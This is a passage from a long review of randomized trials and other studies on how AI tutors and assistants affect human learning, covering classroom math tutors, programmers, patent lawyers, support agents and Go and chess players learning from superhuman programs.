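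The AI may have contributed little even to the smaller gains, which were about what earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor would predict for the same hours of practice. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and only about 15% contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this made no detectable difference to how often pupils used it.

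Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the main obstacle was getting pupils to use the tutor. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the issue with using Khanmigo as a tutor is that "most students don't use it that way." Pupils in the chosen grades averaged only about 11 hours of practice before the tests in the second year. A sailor on the Digital Tutor course would have passed that total within the first few days.

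The third trial, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, found harm. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They randomly assigned 30 instructors, grouped by the courses they taught, to teach with or without an AI study assistant. The assistant used GPT-4o and drew on readings the instructor selected. Instructors could choose whether it explained things directly or acted as a tutor, so some students may have had something closer to a substitute than a tutor.

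Among classes taking the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the assistant. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, with weaker statistical support. Students with access also participated less in activities on the course website, such as quizzes, discussions and assignments, by 0.90 SD. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant displaced other ways of learning. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

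Too few students used the assistant for that explanation to be likely. Only 15% of students in the study used it, according to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026). If 15% of the students with access used it and only they were affected, their grades would have had to fall by an average of almost 2.5 SD to lower the class average by 0.37 SD. Even with twice as many users, their grades would have had to fall by about 1.2 SD on average. A study aid is unlikely to do that much harm. Instructors might have changed how they taught once the assistant was available, or chance might have put tougher graders or weaker classes in one group, a real risk with only 30 instructors. The trial is therefore a reason for caution about adding a tutor to a course, but weak evidence that students who use one learn less.

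*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found the opposite for AI tools that instructors had designed for their own classes. Students gained 0.32 SD, mostly on supervised paper exams where they could not use AI. Those exams are a better test of unaided performance than a final grade, which may include homework. Teachers had a large role in this trial and in Sierra Leone, but the Maryland instructors also chose their assistant's readings and settings, so involving teachers does not guarantee a gain.

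### How honest tutors fail

A tutor can give accurate lessons and still teach very little, and none of the common reasons requires it to flatter or mislead anyone. The simplest is that people don't use it, as in Tennessee, but getting them to use it more does not always solve the problem. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, ran two trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. Children used it more when an adult sat with them, but Oreopoulos and Low report that the children's reading scores did not improve. Learning did improve in a trial in 83 Indian boarding schools. All the schools already had Khan Academy, and Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, credit the improvement to help with running the sessions.

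Some pupils use the tutor a great deal but avoid the work, which researchers call *gaming the system*. A pupil might click through the hints until the last one gives the answer, or try every number until the program accepts one. Baker, Corbett and colleagues reported in 2004 that pupils who often did this with a Cognitive Tutor learned only about two-thirds as much as pupils who used it properly. The gaming may not have caused the whole difference, since pupils who game may also be less interested in the subject. In Tennessee, one pupil demanded the answer from Khanmigo, arguing that there was no point in redoing a problem already marked wrong. That pupil cared about the mark, and if Khanmigo had given the answer, it would have been doing the work for them.

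How much students game tutoring software depends partly on its design and on supervision. In Sierra Leone, conversations aimed at getting answers made up 25% of messages in the first week but only 1% by late November. Teachers were in the room, and the researchers had locked the students' accounts to Guided Learning. A student who uses ChatGPT's study mode at home can usually switch it off.

Even honest practice may not carry over to a later test or a new kind of problem. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tried a mastery rule that kept pupils on an exercise until they got three answers right in a row. More pupils reached three in a row, but the rule alone did not improve their scores a week later. Adding AI help looked more promising, although the gains were only marginally significant and mostly limited to material the pupils had practised. A program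 that records "mastered" after three right answers can overstate what people will be able to do alone.

These failures waste money and time. Khanmigo costs only about $15 per pupil per year, but it also takes up lesson time. The grade 7 classes in Sierra Leone used Gemini for half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks and ended up slightly behind. In most of the other trials, pupils with a tutor did at least as well as those without one. A weak tutor therefore usually leaves people about as skilled as ordinary teaching would have, and those who barely used it are also unlikely to have picked up many of its mistakes.

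The harm can be much greater if an employer relies on skills that its staff never gained. Suppose the machinery company buys its manager a contracts tutor, sees a row of completed modules and stops paying a lawyer to review contracts. If the manager just clicked through the hints, the company has lost its lawyer and gained almost nothing. It may not find out until the tutor is gone and an unusual contract arrives. The company could detect most of the problem by having the manager draft one unfamiliar clause without the tutor, a few weeks after the last lesson, and paying the lawyer for an hour to review it.

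## High-school mathematics with two versions of one chatbot

Few trials of tutoring software compare a tutor with an AI that gives people answers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison in one school, using the same AI model for both.

### One model, two sets of instructions

The experiment took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. The teacher first went over a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem used the same idea as one of the practice problems. The practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades, so students had a reason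 to get the practice answers right even if they learned nothing from them.

Only the practice period differed between classes. The school had placed students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three groups. The control group practised with the textbook and course notes. The second group also had laptops with GPT Base, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a chat window much like ChatGPT's. The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and window but had much longer instructions.

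The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reproduces the instructions given to both versions of the chatbot for one problem, finding the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base was given the problem and told to tutor the student, but also to follow the student's instructions carefully. It usually gave the answer when a student asked for it. GPT Tutor had to ask for the student's working first, give as little information as would help, and never reveal the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct answer, the steps leading to it, and teachers' advice on likely mistakes, such as reading the slope of the first line as 2 instead of 2/3.

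GPT Base was therefore called a tutor, but students could have it do the work for them. The table shows average scores out of 100, adjusted for students' earlier grades and other differences.

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

During practice, students using GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, a difference of 5.4 points, or about 0.2 SD. A simpler comparison of averages, which the researchers had preregistered, gave a smaller but still statistically significant difference of 3.5 points.

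The GPT Tutor group scored 0.4 points below the control group, a difference that chance could easily have produced. The tutor's design prevented the harm, but students who used it did not learn measurably more than students with a textbook. The margin of error allows for a true effect of about 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, so the experiment probably would have detected a gain as large as the one in Sierra Leone.

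A school that looked only at practice scores would have misjudged both chatbots. It would have rated GPT Base better than the textbook and GPT Tutor more than twice as good as the textbook. Both chatbots also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students during practice, but not on the exam.

### Wrong answers and false confidence

GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. The researchers sent GPT Base the students' most common request, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. Only 51% of the replies were correct. About 42% used a wrong method, and 8% used a sound method but made an arithmetic error.

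Bastani and colleagues tested whether students did badly on the exam because they had learned these wrong methods. They compared how often GPT Base got each practice problem wrong with how its users did on the matching exam problem. The chatbot's errors clearly lowered its users' practice scores, but the researchers found no clear sign that its wrong methods carried over to the exam. Its arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although high-school students should find slips easier to catch. The researchers concluded that most students were copying answers without working through them.

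This is some evidence against bias inheritance from an AI that does the work. Students who barely read the chatbot's methods could hardly keep using them. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, and GPT Base often gave different answers to the same question, so students did not always have a consistent error to pick up. The experiment cannot show how much students absorb from a faulty tutor, because GPT Tutor had the correct solutions. A chatbot that always leaves the same exception out of a contract and explains its reasoning to an attentive manager could have a very different effect.

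The chat records support the copying explanation. In the fourth session, 36% of students' opening messages to GPT Base asked for the answer, and another 26% just repeated the question. Students using GPT Tutor in that session most often opened with their own attempt at an answer.

Students misjudged how the chatbots affected them. In surveys after each exam, the GPT Base group did not report learning less or doing worse than the control group. The GPT Tutor group thought they had done better on the exam, although they had not. When asked how much exam time they would give up to have AI help, GPT Base users offered about two minutes more than the control group, and GPT Tutor users nearly four minutes more. Students therefore can't rely on how much they feel they have learned when choosing between a tutor and a chatbot that gives answers.

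### A chatbot that is always right

AI can leave people worse at a task even when its answers are correct, so better models that fix the wrong answers would not remove this risk. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Some participants had GPT-5 in a panel beside a series of problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 the correct solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about ten minutes the panel disappeared without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone.

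In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74%. The true gap was probably smaller, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and people with weak arithmetic could reach three by copying from the AI. The second experiment avoided this problem by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, but was still unlikely to be due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used the AI scored 76% and those who had worked alone scored 89%.

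Liu and colleagues also measured persistence by counting how often people skipped a problem. In the reading experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped 8% of the final problems, compared with 1% in the control group. In the first fractions experiment, the rates were 20% and 11%. But in the second and better-designed fractions experiment, they were only 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that AI reduces persistence is therefore weaker than the evidence that it reduces performance. Participants also received the same pay whether or not they solved anything, and people might give up less readily when a grade or a contract depends on the result.

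How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Participants who had access but said they never used it solved 89%, far more than the control group, even though neither group had any help. Hints may well be better than answers, but this comparison can't establish that.

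### Changing how people ask for help

Two later experiments tried to change how people used an AI without removing it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 adults puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. During the 20 minutes, one group had no help, while the other two could click a button that revealed the correct position of one object. Each click carried a small points penalty, which was lower for one group than for the other.

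The group with cheap AI help used it about twice as often as the group with expensive help. Every group got faster at the puzzles, with the number of correctly placed objects per minute rising by 1.95 without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. With so few participants, the difference between cheap help and no help met only a lenient statistical standard.

Wu and colleagues also found that the share of time people spent thinking before asking predicted how much they improved, while the number of requests did not. Someone who struggled with a puzzle for two minutes and then asked for three positions might learn more than someone who immediately asked for one. Again, people chose their own approach, so the link may not be causal. If it is, the machinery company's manager should try to draft a clause before opening the chatbot.

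*Designing Against Deskilling*, by Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), tested a gentler method on 704 adults in Britain who were practising fractions. The chatbot gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer. After each problem, some participants saw a short message about how they had used the chatbot, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for next. Psychologists call such messages *metacognitive feedback* because they help people monitor their own thinking. Other participants earned ten points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, but only one point if they had asked for the full answer.

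The messages roughly halved the odds that people would ask for an answer and improved their scores on a later test without AI, though the evidence for higher scores was borderline. The points had no clear effect on either. They led people to use the chatbot less overall and may have discouraged some from asking for guidance.

This experiment also weakens the case that access to a chatbot is harmful in itself. People who had the chatbot but neither the messages nor the special points solved 62% of the test problems, against 65% for people who had practised without AI, a difference that chance could easily explain. Maier and colleagues suggest that their chatbot did less harm because people had to ask for a full answer, and fewer than 40% of this group ever did. People who received the messages without the special points solved 67%. As with GPT Tutor, people using the improved design did about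 as well as those who practised without AI, but not clearly better.

### How ready answers displace practice

To find the parallel line in the Turkish exercise, a student must rearrange the first equation to find its slope, remember that parallel lines have equal slopes, put the slope and the given point into the equation for a line, and simplify. A student who copies "2x − 3y + 13 = 0" from the chatbot does none of this, and then has to try some of these steps for the first time in the exam, with different numbers. A student who gets a hint about the slopes of parallel lines is given one step but still has to do the others.

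Trying and failing also shows students what they do not know. Students may find a finished solution easy to follow and mistakenly think they could produce it themselves. This could explain why the GPT Base group didn't notice that they had learned less. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might also give up sooner. After an AI has solved problems in seconds, working alone may seem slower and harder than before. People who never work alone also don't find out what they can do.

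The GPT Base group probably gained less from practice than the control group did. This is probably not deskilling, because the Turkish students had only recently studied these topics.

If lost practice is the cause, an ordinary chatbot should do less harm when people use it to understand something. One experiment found that it can even help. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so, and they almost always used ordinary ChatGPT. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students allowed to use AI, including those who hadn't, scored an average of 0.28 SD higher than the others. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead, though the evidence for this was weaker. Some of the immediate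 gain may have come from cheating, since more students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, but nobody broke them on the second.

More than half of the students with access asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, while 29% had it draft text. Those who mainly had it write for them submitted better essays that day, but a week later their essays without AI were no better than those of students who never had access. ChatGPT probably helped more here than in Turkey because the students had new material to understand and could not complete the task by copying one short answer. The average effect across 14 other experiments was also positive (0.19 SD), though many experiments in this field use specially designed tutors.

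### Longer periods and newer models

In Turkey the exam came straight after practice, and in the fractions and reading experiments people lost access to the AI only moments before the test. Over a longer period, students might make up the lost practice before their final exams, or they might fall further behind each week. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed a commercial mathematics platform for almost three years after ChatGPT's release and found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. It covered millions of interactions but was not a randomized trial. In a training programme for chess players, those who could ask an AI for help whenever they wanted still lagged behind weeks after training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton. They knew that relying on it would hurt their learning but used it anyway.

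GPT Tutor's failure to beat the textbook may also be weak evidence about current tutors. It ran on a 2023 model with simple instructions and helped only when students asked. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*) that much more work was needed on long-term learning. *StudentBench* found that students tutored by 2026 models, also with simple instructions, gained about 6 percentage points more on a test without AI than students who had no tutoring. But its control group watched unrelated videos, which is an easier comparison to beat than the textbook practice of the Turkish control group.

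The Turkish experiment also cannot show which part of GPT Tutor's design prevented the harm, because the chatbot's instructions both gave it the correct solutions and told it to withhold answers from students. Fan adds that trials like this one randomize what students see on the screen, not how they think, so it is plausible but unproven that GPT Tutor prevented the harm by making students do more of the work themselves. Testing this explanation would take a fourth group, whose chatbot has the correct solutions and gives them to anyone who asks, and another exam a few months later.

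## Programmers and lawyers who learn while AI does part of the job

The Turkish students who could get answers from a chatbot mostly copied them. People at work often do part of the job themselves even when an AI helps, and they are responsible for the result, so they may learn something even from an AI that was only meant to save them time. Researchers have looked for such learning in programmers, lawyers and customer-support agents, and have found both losses and gains.

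### What programmers lose when they delegate

Programmers often have to learn a new *library*, a collection of ready-made code. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether an AI assistant hinders this learning. They recruited 52 software developers, most of them junior, who regularly used the programming language Python but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that start one job while waiting for another. Everyone had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. Some developers, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could read their code and write a correct solution on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could and to expect a quiz afterward, which they would take without AI.

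Anthropic, which published the study, reports that developers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, a difference of about 0.74 SD. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, and that time difference could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code, a skill people need for checking what an AI has written. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the task, and the researchers suspect that fixing those errors taught them this skill.

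Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
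| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations averaged about 69%, roughly the same as developers without AI. People who handed all the coding to the AI finished about five minutes sooner than those who worked by hand. People who relied on the AI to fix errors were slower than those who worked by hand, and learned the least.

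These groups are very small. The developers also chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may just have asked better questions. Anthropic makes no causal claim about the six patterns. The quiz came straight after the task, so the study can't show what anyone remembered a month later.

The survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) gives some idea of what practice developers lose when they program with AI. They reported reading less documentation, discussing fewer problems with colleagues, spending less time using a debugger to run code one line at a time, and losing track more often of what their code was supposed to do. Yet they reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. If these reports are accurate, a manager who counts fixed bugs would see little change even though the developers were getting less practice at working out why a program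 fails.

### Open practice and contests that ban AI

Hour-long experiments cannot show the effects of years of practice with AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on short problems and compete for a rating like those in chess. Nobody supervises them, and the site cannot enforce the ban on AI during contests that it introduced in September 2024. Some of these users also reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for individuals. Finalists compete in person, under supervision and without AI, after qualifying rounds that also exclude it.

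Codeforces does not record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practised. Programmers working without AI often submit a solution, learn that it is wrong and try again a few minutes later. Someone who submits an AI's solution is more likely to pass at the first attempt, but if it fails, they may be slow to fix it because they did not write it. Yao combined three measures into one score for AI-style practice: the share of problems solved at the first attempt, the number of attempts per solved problem, and how often people retried within half an hour.

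A very good programmer would also pass at the first attempt more often, but before AI tools appeared, higher-rated users had slightly less AI-like habits on these measures. A bigger problem is that some of the change in habits probably had causes other than AI. Users who joined after June 2021, when the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared, did move towards AI-style practice compared with users who had joined before 2019. But Yao found no sudden change when ChatGPT came out, and the gap between newer and older users was widest on hard problems, where AI was least likely to help.

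Among users who had not reached either final, those who scored one standard deviation higher on AI-style practice tended to gain about 18 fewer rating points, compared with an average gain of 300 points after ChatGPT's release. The link was strongest among people who joined after Copilot's release and close to zero among those who joined before 2019. Yao found no clear link among finalists.

The relationship was reversed at the ICPC finals. Among contestants who had joined Codeforces contests after Copilot appeared, those whose practice had shifted more towards the AI style were on teams that solved more problems. A shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8. The estimate is fragile because only 67 contestants were in this group and teammates share a score.

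Selection could explain both results. Suppose 100 programmers practise with AI, and half think through each solution while the other half paste it in. Those who paste learn little and fail the qualifying rounds. Every finalist has thought through the solutions, so heavier use of AI among finalists may go with better learning. The open website still includes the people who paste, and they lower the average for AI users. A researcher who studied only finalists would wrongly conclude that practising with AI is safe for everybody.

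Yao thinks this is the most likely explanation, but other differences between the groups make it hard to confirm. Finalists often have coaches and teammates who may keep them practising properly. The website result is also based on how AI-like people's practice was, while the ICPC result is based on how much it had changed. On the open website, the amount of change did not predict rating gains. When Yao loosened the rules for who counted as active, which brought in more finalists, AI-style practice was associated with smaller rating gains among them too.

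### Patent lawyers with and without experience

A patent application contains *claims*, sentences that define what the patent protects, and a careless word in one can lose the owner part of that protection. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month randomized trial with lawyers who write these applications. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026) describes the trial in detail in Korean. Of 133 lawyers at 11 American firms, 90 got an AI writing assistant and 43 did not. The assistant could rewrite passages, insert text, comment on drafts and look for inconsistencies.

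The lawyers drafted part of a patent for a fictional invention after about 10 days and again after about 90. Only the AI group could use the assistant. Patent lawyers from another firm marked the drafts without knowing who had used AI. The AI group's drafts were 0.34 standard deviations better in the first round and 0.38 better in the second. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience improved the most.

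After the second draft, everyone reviewed a faulty patent application without AI, correcting the text and commenting on its strengths and weaknesses. Patent lawyers look out for words such as "must" and "essential", which can narrow a patent unnecessarily. Senior lawyers who had worked with the assistant for three months scored 0.45 SD higher than those who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* describes more strong scores and more low scores among those who had used AI.

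Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). With the assistant, the juniors' drafts came closer to the seniors'. A partner who judged the juniors by those drafts could easily have promoted someone who was not ready to review other people's work.

The result for juniors is much weaker than that phrase makes it sound. Of the 24 juniors who completed the unaided review, only seven had worked without the assistant, so three or four unusual people could account for the split. The comparison among seniors is firmer because it includes 67 lawyers. About a third of the lawyers dropped out before the review, but the share was similar in both groups, so dropouts are less likely to explain the seniors' gain. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025),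 the plan registered before the trial, allowed for up to 350 participants.

Google supplied the assistant, paid for the trial, employed six of the seven authors and was a client of every firm that took part. The registered plan and the blind marking limit how much this could have affected the results.

The trial also didn't test how well lawyers would draft if they lost the assistant, because everyone in the AI group had it for both drafts and the unaided task was reviewing. But if AI is going to write most first drafts, reviewing is the skill a firm most needs to keep, and three months of using AI that does the work for them seems to have made experienced lawyers better at it.

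### Law students and support agents

Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota expected AI to weaken law students' understanding of what they were writing about. They tested this in a randomized trial with about 100 second- and third-year students, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026). Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the tasks. Students first had up to 75 minutes to work out an unfamiliar rule of property law from five sources and explain it in a memo. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for this and the other worked without AI. Both groups then worked without AI to answer six multiple-choice questions, with no notes, and to write a second memo applying the rule to a client's case.

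The AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better and took less time, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The AI group did no worse on the questions and wrote better second memos. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, told Law360 that AI had given students a better grasp of the legal framework (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*).

Some of the gain may simply reflect better notes. Students could consult their first memo while writing the second, and Gemini had helped the AI group write a better first memo. Only the multiple-choice questions tested what students could remember on their own, and six questions are too few to detect a modest gain or loss. The trial is good evidence against a large, immediate loss of understanding, but weaker evidence that AI made the students better lawyers.

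In a final task, both groups had 20 minutes to revise their second memos with Gemini. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse because students who had just written a good analysis accepted changes that damaged it.

The clearest case of people learning from a substitute comes from customer support. *Generative AI at work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 agents who answered questions about software by text chat. An AI assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided what to send. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet. Agents with the assistant resolved more problems per hour, and the least skilled improved the most.

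When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, Yao notes in a review of the research. The agents had evidently learned something from its suggestions, even though it was meant to help them finish chats.

The suggestions drew on data from the most productive agents, so a new agent in a difficult chat could see roughly what an expert colleague would write, send it and find out whether it solved the customer's problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues link agents' lasting improvement to how often they followed the suggestions. Among the developers learning Trio, however, those who relied most on the AI learned the least.

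The outage result is limited because it concerns only speed, and a fast reply can be wrong. The company also did not assign the assistant at random, although introducing it in stages makes other explanations less likely. Finally, the agents answered a fairly stable set of questions, so a reply learned in March was probably still useful in June.

### What separates gain from loss

People seem to learn from an AI's work only if they go on thinking about the task. Yao expresses this as a formula, in which *e* is the effort someone puts into practice and *a* is how much they use AI:

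skill = *L*(*e*, *a*), with *L*(0, *a*) = 0

*L* stands for whatever process turns practice into skill. Yao assumes that AI produces no skill without effort, and that it makes each hour of real effort more productive. The support agents fit the second assumption well, but the developers who asked for explanations learned only about as much as those who had no AI. So effort may often only keep AI from reducing how much people learn.

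*Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports another randomized experiment, in which AI narrowed the performance gap between people with more and less education, but a gap remained in a later exercise without AI. Heavy use of AI was associated with much better performance only when people also kept working hard at the task. People who worked hard may have differed in other ways, so this isn't proof of cause and effect either.

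Prior expertise probably matters because it lets people judge what the AI gives them. A senior patent lawyer who sees "essential" in a suggested claim can delete it and think about what should replace it, which is practice in reviewing. A junior who doesn't know the word is dangerous will leave it in, and will either learn nothing or come to believe the word is acceptable.

But the support agents who gained most were the least skilled, so expertise cannot always be necessary. The kind of task may explain the difference. Customers often ask similar questions, so an agent can reuse a good reply without fully understanding why it works. Patents can be faulty in many ways, so a lawyer has to understand why a draft works or doesn't. The tests also differed. During an outage, agents did the same job they had been doing with AI, while the patent lawyers had practised drafting with AI and then had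 to review someone else's draft.

A finished example also has to contain something worth learning. Yao cites research in which AI route suggestions made less skilled taxi drivers more productive without making them more skilled. A suggested route only shows a driver where to go, but a good reply to a customer usually explains how to solve the problem. Brookings argues that today's senior professionals became experts by working through cases unaided, making mistakes and being corrected. The support agents' experience suggests that good examples can replace some of that work, provided people use them immediately and see the result.

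People may also lose skills over longer periods. Yao cites a study of an accounting firm where accountants who relied on automated software lost expertise in work they were still responsible for. None of the AI trials lasted long enough to test for this, and doctors are a better case for studying it.

These results make faulty work harder to count. When the AI fails, people like the support agents may make no more errors than they did before they had it, so *D*, the harm from being out of practice, could be close to zero. But people who can learn good replies from a substitute can also learn bad ones. Suppose the assistant keeps giving agents the wrong refund deadline. Correcting the software fixes its next suggestion, but agents who have memorised the wrong deadline keep repeating it. The company then has both the substitute's errors and some of the lasting errors that a faulty tutor would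 cause.

Even careful users may trust AI too much. In a university programming course, students who used AI heavily for explanations and debugging help, but seldom to generate code, also reported the most trust in AI-generated code, according to *Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026). A student who studies and trusts a wrong explanation may remember the mistake for years.

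## Go and chess players taught by machines stronger than they are

The support agents' AI passed on what the best human agents already knew. Go and chess programs play far better than any person and rarely explain their moves, so it is less obvious that people can learn from them. Players have also studied with these programs for years, long enough that we can ask whether they have picked up the programs' flaws as well as their skill.

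### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Other superhuman programs followed within about a year.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a free program of superhuman strength, to score each move:

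decision quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

If the move chosen by the Go program KataGo would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player's move scores 97. Professionals compete without AI, so the scores measure unaided performance. The average score changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

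Memorising the programs' openings cannot explain all of this improvement. About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves also improved when they came just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendations, and when they came after the 20th move, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence of moves not seen in any earlier game.

Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before the new programs, a new move was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar one, but afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse.

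This is a before-and-after study with no comparison group, but a sudden rise after such a long flat period is hard to explain without the programs. A bigger problem is that the study used KataGo to score every move, so a player who had copied one of KataGo's mistakes would have received full marks.

### Training with chess computers

Chess programs improved gradually, and top players' moves improved fairly steadily over the same decades. Home chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union could hardly get one until about 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this delay to separate the computers' effect from other causes, comparing the two regions with data on over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games.

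Western players pulled ahead of Soviet players after 1977, and the difference faded once Soviet players had chess computers too. Access to the computers added an average of about 11 points to a player's Elo rating, a measure of strength based on results against other rated players. That made a player only about 3% more likely to beat someone who had been equally good. But the average includes players who never used a chess computer and only lived where they were on sale, so actual users probably gained more.

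The gains went mainly to players weaker than the best machine available at the time. The first models played like amateurs at best, so they could teach a strong player little. Players in countries with few chess events also gained more, probably because they had trouble finding human opponents. A chess computer of the 1980s could therefore teach players a lot just by being a strong opponent that was always available.

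Gaessler and Piezunka found that players with access to chess computers were less successful at turning an opponent's blunder into a win. Human opponents sometimes blunder because they are tired or distracted, but the computers did not, so these players had apparently had less practice at spotting such mistakes. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*, the researchers recommend training with both machines and human partners.

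### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it might use ideas that no person has thought of. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such ideas and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

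AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers assumed that each concept corresponds to a set of weights, and that the weighted sum of the activations is higher when the concept is present. To find unfamiliar concepts, they chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves.

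Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers compared the line it chose with lines it rejected, and looked for weights that satisfied this condition at every step *t*:

*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*)

Here *z*⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen line and *z*⁻ for those along a rejected one. Many sets of weights can satisfy the condition, so the researchers took the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

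Many of the candidate concepts were useless, for instance because they applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept was teachable. They collected positions that illustrated it and found an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this weaker version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

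The last filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the more accurate reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

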